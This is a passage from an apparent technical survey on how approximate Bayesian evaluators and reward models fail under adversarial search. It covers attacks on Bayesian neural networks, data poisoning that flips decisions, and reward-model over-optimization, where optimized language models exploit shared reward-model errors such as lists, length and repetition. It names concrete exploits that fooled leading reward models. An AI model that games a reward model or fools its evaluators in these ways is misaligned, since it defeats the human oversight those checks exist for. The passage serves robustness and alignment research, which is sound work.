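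Low efficiency also identified bad inputs. Several events with known data problems scored below 1%, and a recording with a burst of detector noise but no signal scored about 0.001%. Dax and colleagues report that the check flagged adversarial examples too. An evaluator could refuse to score any plan when the efficiency is low, though this would reject some honest but unusual evidence. But the check requires a likelihood that the evaluator can compute, and many simulators don't have one.

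### Training for data that the simulator gets wrong

Most later work on robustness addresses a different problem, the mismatch between simulated and real data. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, train the network on real observations as well, even though nobody knows the true θ for them. This is possible because Bayes' rule implies that

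p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x) = p(x),

which is the same number for every θ. In the fire network, with an alarm and no smoke, the numerator is 0.000980 for fire and 0.016758 for no fire. Dividing each by its exact posterior probability gives 0.0177 in both cases. If an approximation puts the probability of fire at 3% instead of 5.5%, the two ratios are 0.0327 and 0.0173. The difference reveals the error without anyone checking whether there was a fire, so training can penalize it.

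Mishra and colleagues report large improvements on data outside the simulated range, even data far from anything in training, though they call these experiments initial. Another version of the paper reports similar gains on real-world time series and images. The new loss is still an average, but over a wider set of observations.

O'Callaghan and colleagues instead learn a model of the simulator's errors. They first train a network to imitate the simulator's likelihood, then add normally distributed errors whose size and correlations they fit to real observations jointly with the posterior network. They then hold the error model fixed and retrain the posterior network on simulations with these errors added. This improved calibration on several misspecified benchmarks. The method assumes that the errors leave the meaning of θ unchanged, and they acknowledge that fitting the best error model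 of a chosen type doesn't guarantee correct coverage.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the input to a trained network without changing the network. Many networks take a few summary statistics as input instead of the full data. Before querying the network, the method replaces the observed summary with one whose predicted data are closest to the actual data, using a distance that limits the influence of outliers. Khoo and colleagues prove robustness guarantees and report substantial gains with little overhead.

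Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network to give simulated and real observations similar internal summaries. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* tested this method systematically and found that it worked well against noise and other effects missing from the simulator, but could fail when the prior was wrong. A likely reason is that the differences a wrong prior creates between simulated and real data carry information. For example, if most simulated patients are healthy and most real ones are ill, making the two groups' summaries similar removes signs of illness.

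### Networks that predict from tables

TabPFN is a network trained on many synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian prediction. Given a table of labelled examples as context, it predicts the label of a new row in one pass, without further training. Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL, are vulnerable to targeted changes in the rows they classify. Such networks can also be used to generate attacks that work on conventional classifiers, including tree-based ones such as random forests and XGBoost. As a defence, gradually replacing the context examples with adversarially perturbed ones improved robustness on several benchmarks without changing the network's weights.

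*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification data sets, using eight kinds of poisoned or distorted data. TabPFN's average accuracy was higher in every condition, although the difference under one distortion could have been due to chance. The most damaging form of poisoning reduced TabPFN's accuracy from 0.854 to 0.828, and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. Amortized prediction is therefore not always more fragile than the alternatives. However, accuracy measures the inference gap only indirectly, because a wrong label could also come from the prior that the synthetic tables represent.

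### Which defences have faced an adaptive search?

A defence can stop an attack designed for the undefended network and still fail against an adaptive search, which takes the defence into account. Gloeckler and colleagues tested the sensitivity penalty, the two kinds of adversarial training and the ensemble adaptively, by running their search on the defended networks themselves. But the search follows gradients, and the penalty works by making gradients small near ordinary observations. A search that starts there may make little progress even if the network's output changes sharply farther away. Searches with many random starting points, or without gradients, would test whether the penalty merely hides such weaknesses.

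In their main results, Kuzina and colleagues assume an attacker who ignores the repair. In a separate experiment, they included HMC in the attacker's objective and found successful attacks much harder to construct. This is encouraging, but gradients through a long random walk are noisy, so the search may have missed some attacks. They also note that stronger adaptive methods remain to be tried.

The gains reported for self-consistency training, learned error models, minimum-distance summaries and domain adaptation are for mismatches between simulated and real data, not for inputs found by searching for ways to mislead the corrected network. Such a search could explore directions that real errors rarely take, and the network learns little about those directions from real observations.

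An adaptive search against a network checked with importance weights would look for inputs that mislead the network but keep the sample efficiency high. A perturbed input that makes the network miss a whole peak of the posterior would do this, and the k̂ diagnostic also fails to detect a missed peak. The efficiency is 100% if the network reproduces the rest of the posterior perfectly. Dax and colleagues expect their network to cover every peak because its training loss heavily penalizes omissions. But that loss is an average over simulated data, so it does not guarantee coverage for an input that an optimizer has chosen.

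## Do Bayesian neural networks resist attack?

After training, an amortized inference network has one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a posterior distribution over its weights and predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution. If those networks disagree about an unusual input, the averaged prediction has low confidence, and an evaluator could refuse to give a score. Several researchers have argued that this makes Bayesian networks naturally robust to adversarial perturbations.

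The exact posterior over the weights is intractable, so practical systems approximate it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), factorized variational inference or methods that need less compute, such as Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a single network and treats the resulting variants as draws from a posterior.

### Two arguments for robustness

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a Bayesian network can't be confidently wrong if it meets two conditions:

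- Every network in the average gives the correct label a probability of 1 on every training point, and on every altered copy that should keep its label, such as a shifted image.
- Outside small balls around those points, the networks disagree so much that their average is never confident.

They measure disagreement between the networks as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose half the networks give a label a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.06 nats, so the disagreement is about 0.64 nats. If the disagreement is above 0.325 nats, the average must be between 0.1 and 0.9.

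The proof uses the continuity of the network's output, which gives each training point a ball around it where the network stays confident and correct. Outside these balls, the network cannot be confident because of the second condition.

That condition assumes much of the conclusion, and Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a network exists. The theorem also allows perturbations that replace a confident correct answer with an unsure one. An optimizer could exploit this, because a plan's score rises if its estimated chance of doing harm falls from 99% to 50%.

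Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue instead that a gradient-based attacker will find no gradient to follow. They assume that real images lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.

1. Given unlimited data, a large enough network fits the labels perfectly everywhere on the surface. Its loss is constant along the surface, so any gradient must point straight off it.
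2. For each such network, another one gives the same outputs on the surface but has the opposite gradient off it.
3. With an uninformative prior, networks that agree on the data are equally probable, so their gradients cancel in the average.

The result assumes unlimited data, a fully trained network of unlimited size, and draws from the exact posterior. For step 3 to hold, each network must have an opposite, and the two groups must also carry equal total weight. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier cancellation claim as a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks when the surface is a flat subspace.

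A symmetry argument shows why it helps if the data lie on a flat subspace. In a fully connected network with the usual Gaussian prior, reflecting the input space in that subspace changes neither the prior nor the data. The averaged prediction must therefore be the same on both sides, and if it is smooth, it has no slope perpendicular to the subspace at points on it. Photographs are unlikely to lie on a flat subspace, so the argument probably doesn't apply to them.

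Even if the gradients cancelled perfectly on the surface, the network would not be robust. Let z be the distance off the surface, and suppose two equally probable networks give the correct label log-odds of 3 + 10z and 3 − 10z. At z = 0, both give the label a probability of 0.95, and their slopes cancel. At z = 0.5, one gives it 0.9997 and the other 0.12, so the average falls to 0.56. An attack that starts exactly on the surface has no gradient to follow unless it first takes a small random step.

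### Faults in the early experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested their argument on images of digits and clothing, using two standard attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full amount in one step, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps within the same limit. On digits, a network trained with HMC still classified 96% of images correctly after FGSM and 97% after PGD.

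Random changes of the same size reduced the network's accuracy to 85%. A search for the most damaging change should reduce accuracy at least as much as random changes within the same limit, so these figures suggest that the search failed.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, looked for the cause in the published code. They examined four papers that had reported robust Bayesian networks, including both papers on cancelling gradients, and found errors that weakened the attacks or flattered the defence:

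- The attack should follow the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The code for the two papers on cancelling gradients averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead. Very large outputs also caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero.
- The code for all four papers applied softmax twice. Softmax converts raw scores into probabilities. With ten labels, applying it again turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which distorts the loss that the attack is trying to raise.
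- A paper on a robustness penalty attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average, with a step size thousands of times larger than the permitted change.
- A paper on detecting attacks in photographs of cats and dogs clipped its noisy comparison images from a range of 0–255 to 0–1. This made them nearly identical, and the detector looked better than it was.

With the errors fixed, PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on digits to 2%. The new figure appears to be for pixel changes of up to 0.3, so the fall from 97% doesn't measure the effect of the corrections alone. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theorem, which concerns a limit that no real network reaches.

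### A test of four inference methods

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks using HMC, dropout, factorized variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacker knew the whole model and used ten posterior draws at each step. The table gives the percentage of images that small convolutional networks classified correctly. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for clothing, and PGD took 40 steps.

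| Inference | Digits, clean | Digits, FGSM | Digits, PGD | Clothing, clean | Clothing, FGSM | Clothing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| Dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| Factorized variational | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Function-space variational | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| None (ordinary network) | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

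PGD reduced every network's accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. On colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a larger network using any of the three less computationally demanding methods fell to about 4% or 5%. Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks under smaller perturbations either.

A Bayesian evaluator might still be safe if it recognised attacked inputs and refused to score them. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Their strongest attack used 40 steps to change the network's predicted label and 40 more to reduce its uncertainty.

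| Inference | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60 | 41 |
| Dropout | 27 | 29 |
| Factorized variational | 20 | 25 |
| Function-space variational | 18 | 24 |

With the three methods that needed less computation, the networks were usually more confident about attacked images than clean ones, so rejecting uncertain inputs removed mostly clean images. Feng and colleagues say that every method came close to the minimum, but HMC scored better on digits than random rejection.

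They also attacked images that the network should never accept, such as pictures of clothing shown to a network that classifies digits. Small changes to the clothing images reduced the network's uncertainty about them so much that most of the images it rejected were genuine digits. An optimizer could use the same method to get a plan past an evaluator that refuses to score unfamiliar plans.

### Does better inference help?

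HMC's better detection scores suggest that closer approximations give more useful uncertainty. Gal and Smith found more direct evidence by comparing dropout with HMC on images generated from a two-dimensional code. Dropout had "holes", regions far from the training data where it was confident and HMC was not. They exploited these holes with an attack that needs no gradients. It queries the model across a grid of codes and keeps the confident points farthest from the training data. Averaging several dropout networks filled some of the holes. The attack targets an inference gap to the extent that HMC is close to the exact posterior.

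It is less clear whether better inference protects the label itself. In another experiment by Gal and Smith, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, an attack changed 14% of an HMC network's labels, and random noise changed 10%. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. But the attack drew a different network for each gradient, so in effect it averaged gradients, which Feng and colleagues consider weaker than attacking the averaged prediction. *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (2020) also reports excellent robustness for full MCMC inference, but only a marginal improvement when a single network learned to imitate the MCMC average. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine that paper.

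Their own HMC result has the opposite weakness, because the run was short. They discarded 100 draws and kept the next 100, taking 20 steps of size 0.001 for each draw. With HMC's usual settings, momentum alone moves a weight by about 0.02 in that time, so over 100 draws it would wander by roughly 0.2. The draws may therefore cover only a small part of the posterior and behave much like a single network. (The paper's appendix also gives the accuracy of this configuration as about 96%, although the main results list 99.3%.)

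The experiments therefore don't settle whether an exact posterior would resist these attacks. A useful test would run HMC for much longer from several starting points, then test it on both the images that misled the short run and new attacks made against the long run. If the long run resisted, the short run's errors would come from an inference gap. If it also failed, the prior or the model would probably be at fault, and better inference would not help. The test is feasible only for small networks, because HMC is limited in practice to a few hundred thousand weights.

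### What a certificate guarantees

An attack may fail only because its search was poor. A certificate avoids this problem by bounding the output over every input in a region. A common method replaces each input value with an interval and calculates, layer by layer, the range of each unit's output. For a Bayesian neural network, the verifier does this for every network in the average. If three networks give the correct label probabilities of at least 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 throughout the region, their average is always at least 0.6, so no attack within that region can change the predicted label.

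Intervals become loose because they ignore how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 3x lies between 1.2 and 1.8. A network that computes 3x twice and subtracts one from the other always gets 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.6 to 0.6. This looseness can accumulate through layers, so large regions and deep networks are hard to certify. Feng and colleagues note that certificates apply only to perturbations much smaller than those in standard attacks.

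*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) estimates the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is robust at a given input. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent draws are enough to estimate this probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the network's size, but a verifier must check each sampled network. On images of handwritten digits, the estimates for dropout clustered near 0 and 1, and those for HMC and variational inference were less extreme.

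Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, build robustness into training by changing the likelihood to account for perturbations. Feng and colleagues object that the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior. They also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the paper's code, and say that these errors raised an HMC network's accuracy under attack from about 6% to 40%. The criticism of the code applies to the simulated attacks but not to a correctly computed certificate, which doesn't depend on any attack.

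All these guarantees cover the output of the approximate posterior, not its distance from the exact one. Suppose a certificate shows that a perturbation δ can change the approximate score Ŝ(x) by at most c. The error at the perturbed input can then be as large as

|Ŝ(x) − S(x)| + c + |S(x + δ) − S(x)|.

The certificate limits only the middle term. If a plan has an approximate score of 0.8 and an exact score of 0.3, the approximate score overstates the exact one by 0.5 before anyone perturbs the plan, and a certificate with c = 0.02 is still valid. An optimizer that can propose any plan also doesn't have to stay near a certified one.

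### Changing the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't need to perturb the input. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior estimates a treatment's success rate from 12 successes in 20 trials. Its posterior mean is 13/22, or 59%. If someone deletes four of the successes, the mean falls to 9/18, or 50%. The evaluator has computed the correct posterior for the data it received, so the change doesn't come from an error in approximating the posterior.

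Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero developed this kind of attack in 2025 for Bayesian models in general. As Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, explain, the attacker gives each observation Xᵢ a whole-number weight wᵢ: 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it, and 2 adds a copy. The posterior becomes

p_w(θ) ∝ p(θ) × Πᵢ p(Xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ.

The attacker searches for the weights that bring this posterior closest to a chosen target, within a limited number of changes. The 2025 version measured closeness by KL divergence and so required a complete target distribution. The 2026 version can target just a few averages, including the difference in expected value between two decisions. For any quantity h(θ), the effect of a small change in one weight is

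∂E[h]/∂wᵢ = Cov(h(θ), log p(Xᵢ | θ)).

Removing an observation tends to lower the average of h if that observation is more probable under values of θ for which h is high. The search treats the weights as continuous, adjusts them step by step, and then rounds them to whole numbers.

Naveiro and colleagues first attacked a linear regression whose posterior has an exact formula. With 200 observations and a deliberately large limit of 100 changes, they moved the posterior mean of one coefficient from about 2 to about 0. Exact inference therefore doesn't prevent the attack.

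The other two experiments used MCMC on real data. In a survey of 152 soil samples, frequently flooded sites had higher zinc concentrations, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples reduced the estimate to 0.05 and widened the interval to between −0.21 and 0.30. Naveiro and colleagues checked the result with MCMC runs separate from those that guided the search, so it did not depend on particular draws.

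In the last experiment, a regulator used radon measurements from 919 homes to decide whether a new home in one county needed treatment. Treatment cost 2,000, and the expected health cost without it was 2,188, so the regulator should have required it. The attacker deleted the measurements from seven homes, all in other counties. Because the model shares information between counties, this reduced the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Seven deletions would not reverse most decisions, since Naveiro and colleagues chose this county because its original decision was fairly close.

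Poisoning would exploit approximate inference if the altered data changed the approximation much more than the exact posterior. Factorized variational inference is vulnerable to this because deleting a few observations could make it jump between two almost equally probable explanations. An auditor could check whether the approximation caused the change by running a more accurate inference method on the same poisoned data. If both methods give the same answer, the remedy has to address the data or the model.

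Intractable inference also hinders the attacker, who needs new posterior draws after each adjustment. Naveiro and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes exact, independent draws, which MCMC doesn't provide. A faster attack, which ranks the observations only once, never reached its target in the soil survey, even with 40 deletions.

### Putting the attacker in the model

If a model assumes that no one has tampered with the data, but someone has, the natural Bayesian response is to add the tampering to the model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) does this for attacks on new inputs by adding a channel, p(x′ | x, θ), which gives the probability that an attacker turns the clean input x into the observed input x′.

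In the fire network, if someone sees smoke and the alarm is reported silent, the exact probability of fire is 1.8%, and the evaluator recommends not calling. If the model includes a 20% chance that an attacker suppresses any alarm that sounds, the probability of fire given the same report is 17%, well above the 4% at which calling is worthwhile. But if the assumed chance of suppression is only 1%, the probability of fire is 2.7%, and the evaluator still recommends not calling. The defence changes the recommendation only if the assumed chance is above about 2.6%.

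Arce and colleagues propose two ways to use such a channel. A *reactive* defence keeps the ordinary training procedure and, for each new input, averages over the clean inputs that could have produced it. It assumes that the true label depends on the clean input and not on the attacker's changes. It also needs a model of clean inputs and a way to compute the channel's probabilities, which is unavailable for many realistic attacks. The simplest version uses the training data as the model of clean inputs, so it must store the whole training set. It also assumes that the new input carries almost no information about the weights. A more adaptive version drops that assumption and needs about as much computation.

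A *proactive* defence does the work during training. It gives each training point an imaginary attacked version and replaces the usual likelihood with an average over attacks:

p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) = ∫ p(yᵢ | x′, θ) p(x′ | xᵢ, θ) dx′.

This method needs only simulated attacks, not a model of clean inputs, and it doesn't slow prediction. If the channel always produces one worst-case attack and the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against types of attack not seen in training.

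The enlarged model has a well-defined exact posterior, but computing it is at least as hard as before, so the evaluator still relies on an approximation. An optimizer can search for errors in that approximation or choose an attack to which the channel assigns too little probability. The framework also assumes clean training data, and Naveiro and colleagues call extending it to poisoning a natural next step.

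## Does uncertainty in a reward model stop it from being over-optimized?

Developers of language models routinely run a large search against a reward model, an approximate evaluator that learns to predict human preferences. It learns from comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance.

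Optimizing for a reward model's scores usually improves responses at first. With further optimization, the scores may keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimization. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. A heavily optimized language model, asked to name a company that gives back to its community, repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored this response at 7.1, while a much larger reward model scored it at −0.9. A reward model with a good estimate of its own uncertainty could lower the scores of such responses, because they look nothing like its training data.

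### Measuring the strength of a search

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of its output distribution from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more common. It can therefore produce responses the original model almost never would.

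Collecting human judgements at every stage of a search is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for high proxy scores and tracked the gold score. With d = √KL, the gold score closely followed

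best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. It would take about 200 billion samples to bring the gold score back down to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

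The same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both searches, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it to reach a given proxy score. Gao and colleagues also point out that the gold score would have kept rising if the proxies' errors had been independent and normally distributed. Since it fell, the errors must have heavier tails or depend on the response in some systematic way.

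*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a newer law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's results, which came from a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

### Approximate posteriors over reward

The exact posterior over a reward model's weights, given all the recorded human choices, would imply a distribution over the reward of any response. But that posterior is intractable, as it is for Bayesian neural networks.

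The most common substitute is an ensemble. Designers train k copies of the reward model with different random seeds and treat their scores for a response, R₁ to R_k, as draws from the posterior. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine them:

- mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- minimum: min Rᵢ
- variance-penalized: R̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

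The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five members' scores | True value | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

One member overrates B, so the mean ranks B above A. The other two rules correct this, but every rule ranks C first because all five members overrate it.

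If the posterior were exact and the model right, the mean would be the correct score, by Smith and Winkler's theorem. The minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic rules that protect against a posterior that may be wrong. Suppose an adversary can replace the posterior p over a response's reward r with another distribution q, and chooses q to minimize the expected reward plus a penalty of τ KL(q‖p) for departing from p. The lowest total it can achieve is −τ log E_p[e^(−r/τ)]. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2τ), which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses this kind of robust optimization to argue for reward models that output a distribution instead of one number.

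Yang and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which needs only one trained reward model:

1. Train the reward model as usual. Its weights are then close to a peak of the posterior.
2. Measure how sharply the log posterior curves around that peak. The inverse of this curvature is a covariance matrix, Σ, for the weights.
3. For each response, compute g, the slope of its reward with respect to each weight. The reward then has an approximately normal posterior, centred on the ordinary score, with variance gᵀΣg.

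The approximation covers only a small set of weights added during fine-tuning, which keeps the matrix manageable. A response's reward is uncertain if it depends on weights that the data only loosely determine. Suppose one weight has a posterior variance of 0.01 and another has a variance of 1. A reward that depends on just one of them, with a slope of 3, has a variance of 0.09 if it is the first weight and 9 if it is the second. The approximation misses all but one peak of the posterior.

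*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for another substitute, one that uses less memory and computation than an ensemble. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a variational reward model that infers a posterior from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is used.

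### Tests against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a language model with 1.4 billion. Their main experiments used ensembles of five proxies with 44 million parameters each. The proxies in an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

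With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores led to no over-optimization, but taking the mean still led to it when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final gold score. Ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were about as large as the language model.

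In these experiments, the search maximized the combined score, so it could exploit responses that all five members overrated. Best-of-n sampling could find such responses only among those the original model produced, but reinforcement learning could make them more common with every step, which may be why it still over-optimized.

Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation in a similar set-up, with a proxy of 70 million parameters and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold score of the responses selected using the ordinary reward model eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the reward's variance or standard deviation helped considerably, and combining the Laplace approximation with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone. The search maximized the penalized score, but again only among samples from the original model, so it couldn't construct a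 response whose uncertainty the approximation would underestimate. Yang and colleagues also say the method achieved the highest gold score in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which would be a harder test, but their detailed results are for best-of-n sampling.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

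On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring response differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, so combining them did less to correct their individual errors.

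In best-of-n sampling, a much larger reward model was used to compare the selected summaries with unselected ones. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had chosen it, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining had. The method of combining the ensemble's scores made little difference, and taking the mean was usually best or close to it.

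The policies in reinforcement learning trained on the ensemble's own score, so they were free to search for responses that its members wrongly agreed about. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such errors:

- In a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although it was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
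- They also copied passages twice as long from the original posts.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
- These summaries also left out numbers.

One weakness of the list example is that only three of the five members, when used alone, pushed the share of lists to about 50%, and the ensemble score was the mean, which a few high scores can raise. Using the minimum might have limited the increase in lists. But all members gave higher scores to longer Reddit summaries and to shorter, vaguer factual ones.

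Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries. Each member learns to add about one point per standard deviation of extra length, and this bonus has a standard deviation of 0.1 across members. A summary that is ten standard deviations too long then has a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leaves 9. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 leaves 9.5, and the score under this penalty keeps rising until the summary is a hundred standard deviations too long.

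Adding members to an ensemble of reward models doesn't remove an error they share. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.84, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 0.80. The five members' scores have an expected variance of 0.16 around their own mean, so using their disagreement to estimate the remaining error variance gives a figure about five times too small.

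Real reward models seem to have this problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Collecting new labels where the ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than collecting them at random. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because the ensemble's members all started from the same language model.

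### Using disagreement to find errors

Disagreement can still help designers find a reward model's errors before an optimizer does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. For each prompt x, the attacker looks for a response y that solves

maximize R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x),

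where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model, and T(x) is R₁'s average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. Setting λ well above 1 (they tried 8, 10 and 12) favours responses that R₂ considers bad, instead of good responses that R₁ merely likes more. In a test with a gold model, equal weights reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

They also attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model ranked the attacker's response above another response but the judge preferred the other one. The table gives the success rates for three kinds of judge, along with a flaw the attack found in each reward model.

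| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Responses it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | repetitions of the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | text without punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also have fooled the language-model judges, which would make the success rates measured with those judges too low. When humans judged the results, an existing attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded against these reward models in at most 20% of cases.

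They also measured how well disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad response. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses, where an uncertainty penalty would mostly add noise, and −0.70 on the attacker's responses. Part of the stronger correlation probably comes from the search, which selected responses that the second model scored low. Even so, the result suggests that disagreement is more useful for detecting extreme responses than for ranking ordinary ones.

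As a defence, the researchers added about 1,000 attacks to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labelled as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. In reinforcement learning against the new reward model, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

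This search targeted the uncertainty estimate by rewarding the attacker for responses on which the reward models disagreed. An optimizer facing a pessimistic ensemble would instead look for responses that all the members score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it. Later optimization of the retrained reward model could exploit such responses, but its score no longer included an uncertainty estimate. The longer training runs are therefore evidence that the retraining helps, but not that uncertainty penalties do.

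### Best-of-n with a guarantee

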